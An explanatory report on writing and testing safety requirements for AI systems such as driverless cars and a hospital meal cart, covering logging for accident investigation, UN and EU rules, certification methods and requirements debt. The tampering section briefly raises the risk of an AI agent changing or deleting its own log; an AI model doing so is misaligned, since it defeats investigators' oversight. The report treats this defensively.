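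A tailored requirement for this monitor might be: "When visibility on a motorway falls below 120 metres, the monitor shall raise an alarm within one second in at least 99 of 100 cases. It shall raise no more than one false alarm in 100 hours. After an alarm, the car shall slow to 60 km/h within ten seconds and leave at the next exit." Testers would need about 300 independent cases of fog without a late or missing alarm to support the detection rate, and about 300 hours of driving in clear air without a false alarm to support the limit on false alarms.

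### What an investigator will ask

Engineers can work out what to log from the questions someone will ask when investigating an alarm or an accident.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| What did the model receive? | Raw sensor data, and the input after pre-processing |
| Which model was running? | Versions of the model and the software around it |
| Which settings did it use? | Decision thresholds, ODD limits, active functions |
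| What did it produce? | Detections with their confidence, predicted paths, commands to the brakes |
| Did a monitor react? | Each monitor's readings, alarms and fallbacks |
| What did people do? | Takeovers, dismissed warnings, remote instructions, and what the display showed at the time |
| In what order did these things happen? | Timestamps from synchronised clocks |

Logging only the model's final output is rarely enough to explain a failure. After the 2018 Uber crash, a log of braking commands would have shown only that the car reacted late. It reacted late because its software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian and discarding her earlier positions. When a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin in January 2026, the decisive event was a remote assistant's wrong answer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and versions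 miss failures like this one, in which people misunderstand who is responsible or fail to exercise oversight.

The requirements should also cover clock synchronization. If the car's clock and the remote assistant's differ by half a second, an instruction that arrived just after an alarm can appear to have come before it.

Because a log of alarms alone cannot show what the monitor missed, developers should also save a small random sample of ordinary frames, perhaps one in 10,000, and have people check them. The sample would provide a measured value for *b* in the formula above, to replace the guess made before release. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), detecting a gradual shift in such data can be a reason to retrain the model and the monitor and to revise the safety case.

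### Storage, privacy and tampering

A car cannot store all the data its sensors produce. Eight two-megapixel cameras that each record ten uncompressed colour images a second produce about 480 megabytes a second, or 1.7 terabytes an hour. Cars can continuously log short event records and hold detailed data in a temporary memory that they constantly overwrite. A trigger such as a collision then saves the last few seconds permanently. The choice of trigger matters because if an event does not set it off, the detailed data is lost within seconds.

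To reproduce a decision later, the manufacturer also has to keep every released version of the model and its software, since a logged version number is useless without the files. Systems that make random choices, as many language models do, must also log the random seed or the full output.

Detailed logs are a privacy problem. Car cameras film faces and number plates, medical systems store images of patients, and conversations with a chatbot can contain almost anything. Developers can save short clips, restrict who may open them and delete them after a fixed period, but that period has to be long enough for complaints to arrive. Blurring faces also protects privacy, but it may remove evidence of where a pedestrian was looking. The requirement should therefore specify what question each type of data is needed to answer.

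The company that keeps the log may also be the one at fault, so an investigator needs to know that nobody has altered it. A common protection is to store a hash with each entry, a short fingerprint calculated from the entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes every fingerprint after it. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the system should regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party. This still doesn't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it. An AI agent with access to files must also have no permission to change or delete its own log.

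### Data storage for automated driving

UN News (2026) reports that a UN regulation adopted in June requires every automated vehicle to have a data storage system, and requires manufacturers to monitor performance and report on it after release. The regulation, No. 185, still has to pass a treaty procedure. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will come into force at the end of January 2027.

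A conventional crash recorder works like a black box. Vollmer explains in *Automated Driving is Becoming more Concrete* that the new data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) also records the state of the automated driving system and the driver. According to the recommendations summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, the vehicle has to log the time whenever someone switches automated driving on or off, the vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD), or a fallback begins. It also has to record its movements and sensor information continuously around triggers such as collisions.

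GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the working group agreed in April 2026 to make camera images mandatory from seven seconds before a trigger to seven seconds after it. That window would have covered the Uber crash, where the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The rules are weaker on dangerous events without a collision. In March, according to GlobalAutoRegs, the group was still working out how to define near misses. A car that illegally passes a school bus without touching anyone might therefore save no images unless the manufacturer adds its own trigger.

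The sampling rate also matters. For conventional crash recorders, the group chose ten samples a second over two, although industry objected to the burden. At two samples a second, a car travelling at 50 km/h moves seven metres between records. Several of the classification changes before the Uber crash came a tenth of a second apart, so a slow recorder could have missed them.

Investigators will need to read the data without the manufacturer's private tools. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes an interface based on a public standard, whether the data are stored in the vehicle or elsewhere. The vehicle's display must show when automated driving was switched on or off, though data protection rules limit access to the exact times. The question of fire-resistant storage was unresolved in February.

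### Article 12 and the logging standards

The EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI in many other fields, such as recruitment and medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must serve three purposes, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*: helping to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation. These duties apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

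The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Bauer Group's *Record-Keeping* notes that organisations using high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months.

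For every other system, Article 12 sets a general requirement without specifying which events are relevant, how much detail to record or how to protect the records. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* proposes logging each use of the model with identifiers for its datasets and training run, so that engineers can trace a bad answer to the data behind it. It is debatable whether the law also requires a record of human oversight for every system, but an investigator will want one whenever a person could have stopped the error.

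Two standards should eventually make the duty more concrete. ISO/IEC 24970 describes logging capabilities and how to structure the records, and StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* lists it as a final draft. The European draft EN 18229-1 contains the requirements meant to support the AI Act. According to the German engineering association VDE, it covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what to log for monitoring after sale, and what the instructions for use must contain.

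*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) noted in June that neither standard was final. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date and lists the draft as not yet harmonised, so following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Both standards rely on risk management to select which events to log. A developer who has already traced hazards to monitors and fallbacks has identified most of these events and can write a requirement such as: "For every fallback, the log shall contain the monitor's readings for the preceding ten seconds, the model version and any human response, with times accurate to 0.05 seconds."

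## Writing, approving and updating the requirements

Developers should keep a record of each requirement with nine entries: source, conditions, measure, limit, confidence, reasons, test method, owner, and the events that reopen it. The source is the hazard, threat or law that makes the requirement necessary. The confidence is how sure testers must be that the true error rate is within the limit. The owner keeps the record current. An engineer who wants to change a camera two years after release can use the record to check whether the change affects the requirement, which the wording alone rarely shows.

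### A meal cart, by day and by night

In an invented example, a driverless cart carries meals along an outdoor path between two hospital buildings at up to 2 metres a second. A neural network detects people in camera images, a conventional controller applies the brakes, and a pressure-sensitive bumper stops the cart on contact. The hospital's safety board accepts an average of at most one injury in ten years from the cart hitting someone.

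The engineers work back from that target. The cart makes 20 daytime trips and finds two people in its way on each, or 146,000 in ten years. The engineers assume that 99 in 100 people step aside by themselves and that the bumper prevents an injury in four out of five collisions. The number of encounters in which a miss by the detector would injure someone is then:

146,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 292

A miss rate of one in 292 encounters would use up the whole target, so they set the limit at one in 300. The cart travels 1 metre in the half-second before the brakes act, then needs another 2 metres to stop when braking at 1 m/s². A margin of 1 metre brings the required detection distance to 4 metres.

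The hospital then asks for ten more trips each night. On each trip, one person is in the cart's way. People are less likely to notice the cart in the dark, so the engineers assume that only 95 in 100 will step aside. Frost could also halve the braking, which would raise the stopping distance to 5 metres.

| Entry | Daytime only | With night trips |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hazard: the cart runs into a person on the path | Same hazard, analysed again for darkness and frost |
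| Conditions | Daylight, path dry or wet but above 3 °C, people standing, walking or in wheelchairs | Also darkness, frost and people in dark clothing |
| Measure | Share of encounters in which the detector has not reported the person by 4 metres | 4 metres by day, 6 metres at night |
| Limit | 1 in 300 | 1 in 700, by day and by night |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% for day and night separately |
| Reasons | 292 critical encounters in ten years, 3 metres to stop | 657 critical encounters, up to 5 metres to stop |
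| Test method | 900 independent staged approaches without a miss | 2,100 by day and 2,100 at night |
| Owner | The cart maker's safety engineer, with approval from the hospital board | Same people, with a new approval |
| Reopened by | A new camera, model or route, more trips, or any collision | Also any change to the path lighting |

Adding night trips makes the daytime limit stricter, even though daytime conditions haven't changed. The night trips add 365 critical encounters, and the target of one injury now covers all 657. If the team had kept the old requirement and added a separate night limit of one in 365, the cart could cause about two injuries in ten years.

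The 900 daytime approaches from the original test count towards the new 2,100 only if the model stays the same. If the developers retrain it on night images, as they probably have to, the testers must start again.

Changing the cart may reduce the testing needed. If a lamp and a bell make people step aside as often at night as by day, the night trips add only 73 critical encounters. The limit then becomes about one in 400, and the testers need 1,200 approaches by day and 1,200 at night. At five minutes per approach, this saves 150 hours of testing.

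The entry for reasons also helps a reviewer find weak assumptions. For example, "99 in 100 step aside" is a guess until someone counts how many people do. People in wheelchairs may be slower to move and, because they sit lower, harder to detect. If so, the detector will more often miss the people who most depend on it, and the calculation will underestimate the injuries.

The requirement still has to be written clearly. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) recommends fixed sentence patterns in which "while" introduces a state, "when" a trigger, and "if" an unwanted event such as a fault. For the cart, this gives: "While the cart is moving in daylight on a path above 3 °C, when a person is within half a metre of its planned route, the detector shall report the person before the cart comes within 4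 metres. It shall fail to do so in no more than one of 300 encounters."

A pattern improves a requirement's grammar but doesn't supply its content. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the alarms of an automatic insulin pump must not "unnecessarily distract or disturb" intensive care nurses, but someone still has to decide how many alarms an hour are unnecessary.

### Checking a requirement before testing it

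The daytime test would take 75 hours at five minutes per approach, so it makes sense to look for faults in the requirement first. Reviewers can check four things.

Reviewers first trace each requirement up to a hazard and down to a test. They look for hazards that no requirement covers, and for requirements that may waste testing time because they aren't based on a hazard, threat or law. Hawkins and colleagues also expect developers to explain why each detailed requirement preserves the intent of the broader one, not just link the two in a database.

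Requirements also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose the hospital's caterers ask that the cart brake no harder than 0.6 m/s² so that soup doesn't spill. The stopping distance then grows to about 4.3 metres. If the detector reports everyone at 4 metres and the brakes stay within the caterers' limit, both pass their tests, but the cart still hits people because it can't stop in time.

Reviewers can check whether a requirement is measurable by asking two testers to judge the same recordings. If one counts a person standing beside the path as "in the way" and the other does not, the wording needs a distance, such as the half-metre in the cart's requirement.

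The hardest check is whether the requirement adequately addresses the hazard. Reviewers assume that the system meets the requirement perfectly and look for ways the accident could still happen. If someone steps out of a doorway 2 metres ahead of the cart while it is travelling at full speed, even a perfect detector cannot prevent a collision. The cart also needs a speed limit near doors, but testing the detector against its requirement would not reveal this.

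### From the requirement to an assurance case

SACE, from the University of York, builds these checks into an assurance case for autonomous systems such as driverless cars and delivery robots. Its eight stages start with the operating conditions and dangerous scenarios, move on to requirements, design and failures, and end with operation outside the intended conditions and then verification. At the end of each stage, developers fill in an argument template with claims about their system and the evidence for them.

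Hawkins and colleagues repeat the argument at every level of the design. For the cart, the levels might be the whole vehicle, then its sensing, control and braking, then the detector. Developers have to show that the requirements at one level capture every requirement from the level above. They then support each requirement with evidence at its own level, a more detailed design, or both. The guidance refers developers to AMLAS for machine learning components.

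The next table adapts some of these claims to the cart. The evidence is invented.

| Claim | Evidence for the cart |
|---|---|
| The detector's requirement captures the intent of "the cart shall stop for people" | The calculation of 4 metres and one in 300, with the reviewers' comments |
| The detector passed its tests | The results of the 900 approaches |
| The test cases are sufficient | A breakdown by weather, clothing, posture and place |
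| The test set-up resembles the real system | A comparison of the test path and camera with those at the hospital |
| The testing is trustworthy | A log of who tested what and when, and which problems arose |

This structure makes it harder to present a good test result as proof of safety. The traffic sign team, for example, would have had little evidence for the first claim.

Hawkins and colleagues also ask for an argument about what happens outside the normal conditions. One option is a reduced operating domain, a narrower set of conditions that applies after a fault or in a difficult situation. In their example, a passenger shuttle with a failed long-range sensor continues at low speed. The meal cart could also run at low speed in frost. At 1 metre a second, it would stop within 1.5 metres even with half the braking, so a detection distance of 4 metres would be enough at night too.

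The whole argument depends on what "sufficiently safe" means, which Hawkins and colleagues treat as outside their scope. They expect developers to have an agreed definition already, but describe how hard it is to find one. When the UK's Law Commission asked the public whether a driverless car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average driver, no option won a majority.

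### Who chooses the limit

If the cart maker chooses the limit, it has a reason to make the limit easy to meet, and it can do so without changing the safety target. Suppose the detector misses one person in 150, nearly twice the limit of one in 292. The maker could argue that 995 people in 1,000 step aside, instead of 990. The number of critical encounters then falls from 292 to 146, the limit becomes one in 146, and the detector passes. An auditor who checks only the final limit and the test results would not notice the changed assumption.

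A catalogue with fixed limits prevents this, but the limits may not suit the product. For example, a general rule that detectors must find 99% of people would allow three times too many misses for the cart, but would be needlessly strict for a camera that counts visitors in the hospital lobby.

TÜV Austria, an inspection company, lets the limits vary but standardises how developers justify and test them. Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*, explain the method, which has three parts:

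- The developers define the application domain statistically. They describe the intended use, the technical requirements for the inputs, and how to draw a random sample of cases, so that someone else can repeat the test.
- They derive minimum performance requirements from the business case, legal duties and a risk analysis.
- Testers check these requirements on independently sampled data that played no part in development.

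The domain definition is usually a text, and people may read it differently. For example, they may disagree about whether "wet path" includes a puddle 5 centimetres deep. Schweighofer and colleagues borrow a solution from product liability law and ask how an average informed user would understand the description. This gives auditors a way to settle disputes, but it is less exact than the statistical tests that follow.

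In a worked example, a system needs an accuracy above 90% and gets 94% of the test cases right. With 100 cases, a system whose true accuracy is only 90% would do at least this well 11.7% of the time. Schweighofer and colleagues allow at most 5%, so the system does not pass. With 200 cases and the same 94%, the probability falls to 3.2%, and the system passes.

They also want stricter tests when a system has several requirements, because each test is another chance of a false pass. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of requirements. With two requirements, the threshold would be 2.5%, and 188 correct answers out of 200 would no longer be enough. This seems too strict for a certificate that requires passing every test. To be certified, a system that falls short on one requirement would still have to pass the test for that requirement, and it would do so at most 5% of the time,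 however many other tests there are. The correction makes more sense when auditors report each pass separately.

The method's strongest support comes from the mistakes that TÜV Austria's auditors have found. Some developers trained and tested only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, although they planned to sell across Europe. Others ignored weaknesses in rare cases because the overall score looked good. Two other listed mistakes are imitating difficult conditions with image filters instead of recording them, and trusting a model because a heat map highlights the middle of the object. Both resemble choices in the traffic sign audit by BSI, ZF and TÜViT.

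The method does less to stop a developer from choosing a lax limit. Schweighofer and colleagues say the strictness of the statistical test should depend on how much remaining risk the developers are willing to bear. But patients and visitors would bear most of the risk from the meal cart. The work would be better divided if the hospital board or a regulator set the injury target, the developers derived the detector's limit, and an independent reviewer approved the assumptions before anyone saw the test results. Aviation already works partly this way, since developers start from accepted failure probabilities for each level of severity.

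### An attempt to certify an art installation

In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) tested a public catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer by applying it to part of RIOT, an art installation that shows a film about a dangerous riot. A webcam films the viewer's face, a small neural network classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes accordingly.

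The catalogue starts with a profile of the system and a rating of how much protection it needs in six areas. Autischer and colleagues rated four areas as medium risk and examined two of them, reliability and fairness, in detail. They judged that reliability could be certified with better documentation and robustness tests. Fairness would need major work before it could be certified, because nobody had defined a fairness measure or the groups to compare.

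Much of the difficulty came from missing information. The artists and developers had not published which trained model the installation used or which emotions they had trained it on, so Autischer and colleagues had to assume both. The development team had stopped working on the installation years earlier. The lead developer answered questions but no longer knew some of the details.

Some of the catalogue's questions were nearly identical, which slowed the work, and the catalogue offered little guidance on how to answer them. It relies on documents and does not require the auditor to examine the code directly. Autischer and colleagues still found it thorough and particularly liked the overview of the system's life cycle. They do not report how many hours the assessment took.

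An abandoned artwork is an unusual candidate for certification, so the attempt is weak evidence of how a company with an active team would fare. The fairness result applies more widely. An auditor can ask which groups a system must treat equally and how large a difference is acceptable, but cannot test fairness until somebody answers. Even for reliability, Autischer and colleagues concluded that the system performed "well enough within its defined scope" but gave no threshold for "well enough".

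### Laws and standards in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act will leave many of these choices to developers, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed its duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit assessment, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices begin on 2 August 2028. Developers will have to decide what level of accuracy is appropriate and whom their data should represent. Schweighofer and colleagues point out that the Act requires representative data without defining exactly what this means for machine learning.

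The amendment also changed which law applies to machines. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that AI in machinery will come under a sectoral approach, so that the AI Act and the machinery regulation don't overlap. The maker of a meal cart would therefore have to check the machinery rules before entering a legal source in the record.

A draft European standard, prEN 18228, is meant to support the AI Act's rules on risk management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. Providers also need criteria for the overall risk that remains after all safeguards, and management is responsible for the policy for setting these criteria. The cart maker's managers would therefore have to justify the figure of one injury in ten years rather than leave it to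 the engineer who tests the detector.

The standard is unfinished. Germany's public comment period ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date and lists the draft, like the one on logging, as not yet harmonised.

In aviation, EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An EASA paper from September 2026 still describes it as a proposal and lists a draft update of EASA's guidance from June, but not the planned second proposal for individual areas of aviation. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants what the limits of the operational domain are, what the system should not be used for, and whether the human role is realistic when something goes wrong. Applicants would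 have to tailor all three to their system, along with the performance they promise and the evidence for it.

ED-324, the planned aviation standard for developing and assuring systems with machine learning, is also still a draft. *WG-114*, the EUROCAE page for the working group writing it, gives target dates of 31 December 2026 for the standard and June 2027 for the supporting material. Fateh Kaakai, one of the group's chairs, co-wrote the take-off example in which the AI component covered a wider range of altitudes than the model inside it. If the standard follows that approach, developers will have to specify conditions for the component and the model separately.

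ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, in December 2024. Developers who use it derive safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, then set requirements for the data. They still have to supply the limits for their own function. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification, which is a preliminary document that ISO can later replace with a full standard.

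BSI published a draft of A5 (AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture) in July 2026. According to usd, BSI accepted comments until 31 August and based the audit method on ISAE 3000, an international auditing standard, and on its own earlier C5 approach. Developers have to add the conditions, measures and limits for their product.

### When requirements fall behind

Any of these documents, or a new model or sensor, could change a requirement after engineers have approved it. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about this problem in car perception systems. "Requirements debt" is their term for outdated, incomplete or contradictory requirements that a team puts off fixing, which makes later work harder.

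Semantic drift occurs when the written requirement no longer matches what the system does. For example, a team might add a function that predicts where pedestrians will go without specifying how far ahead or how accurately it must predict, which leaves testers with no limit to test against. A new camera or laser scanner can cause similar problems because other requirements depend on its range and resolution. If the team doesn't recalibrate, the software that combines the sensor data works with wrong assumptions.

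Rules also change at different speeds in different places. An engineering manager said Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety rating programme, used to be the only set of tests to consider, but individual countries now have their own variations. Carmakers then maintain several versions of a requirement and have to work out which ones a new model affects.

The record should state which limits developers may trade against each other and who can approve the trade. A machine learning engineer said that any regression in performance should be "justified by an improvement somewhere else that may be more important". This rule is sensible for choosing between models when there are no fixed limits, but dangerous for safety requirements. If a new version of the cart's detector finds more people overall but fewer people in wheelchairs, the better average doesn't make up for the drop.

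The interviews are good evidence that practitioners expect requirements to keep changing, but weaker evidence that debt accumulates in all the ways Saeeda and Abraham describe. Many of the quoted remarks mention a change but no neglected requirement. For example, the argument that new kinds of computer will make old test results obsolete rests on one person's remark about a future move to quantum computing. Saeeda and Abraham acknowledge that the sample does not support statistical generalisation, and they did not measure how often outdated requirements reach a released car.

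Their practical suggestions are still useful. They recommend a register of overdue tests and compliance gaps, version-controlled links between requirements, data and models, and a safety case that developers update with each retraining. They also want requirement changes to go through the same automated process as software changes. For the cart, that process could block a new model until the owner has reviewed every requirement that lists "new model" as a reopening event. A similar block might have helped with Waymo's school bus fault, which arrived in an ordinary software release, but only if someone had already written the requirement.

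A register also needs to specify what the system may do until it is retested, or it only records that the system is running untested. An entry for the cart might read: "Camera replaced on 3 March. The safety engineer shall repeat all 900 approaches by 30 April. Until then, the cart shall travel at no more than 1 metre a second." At that speed, the cart stops within a metre on a path without frost, so it could still avoid a person even if the new camera detected them much later than the old one would have.
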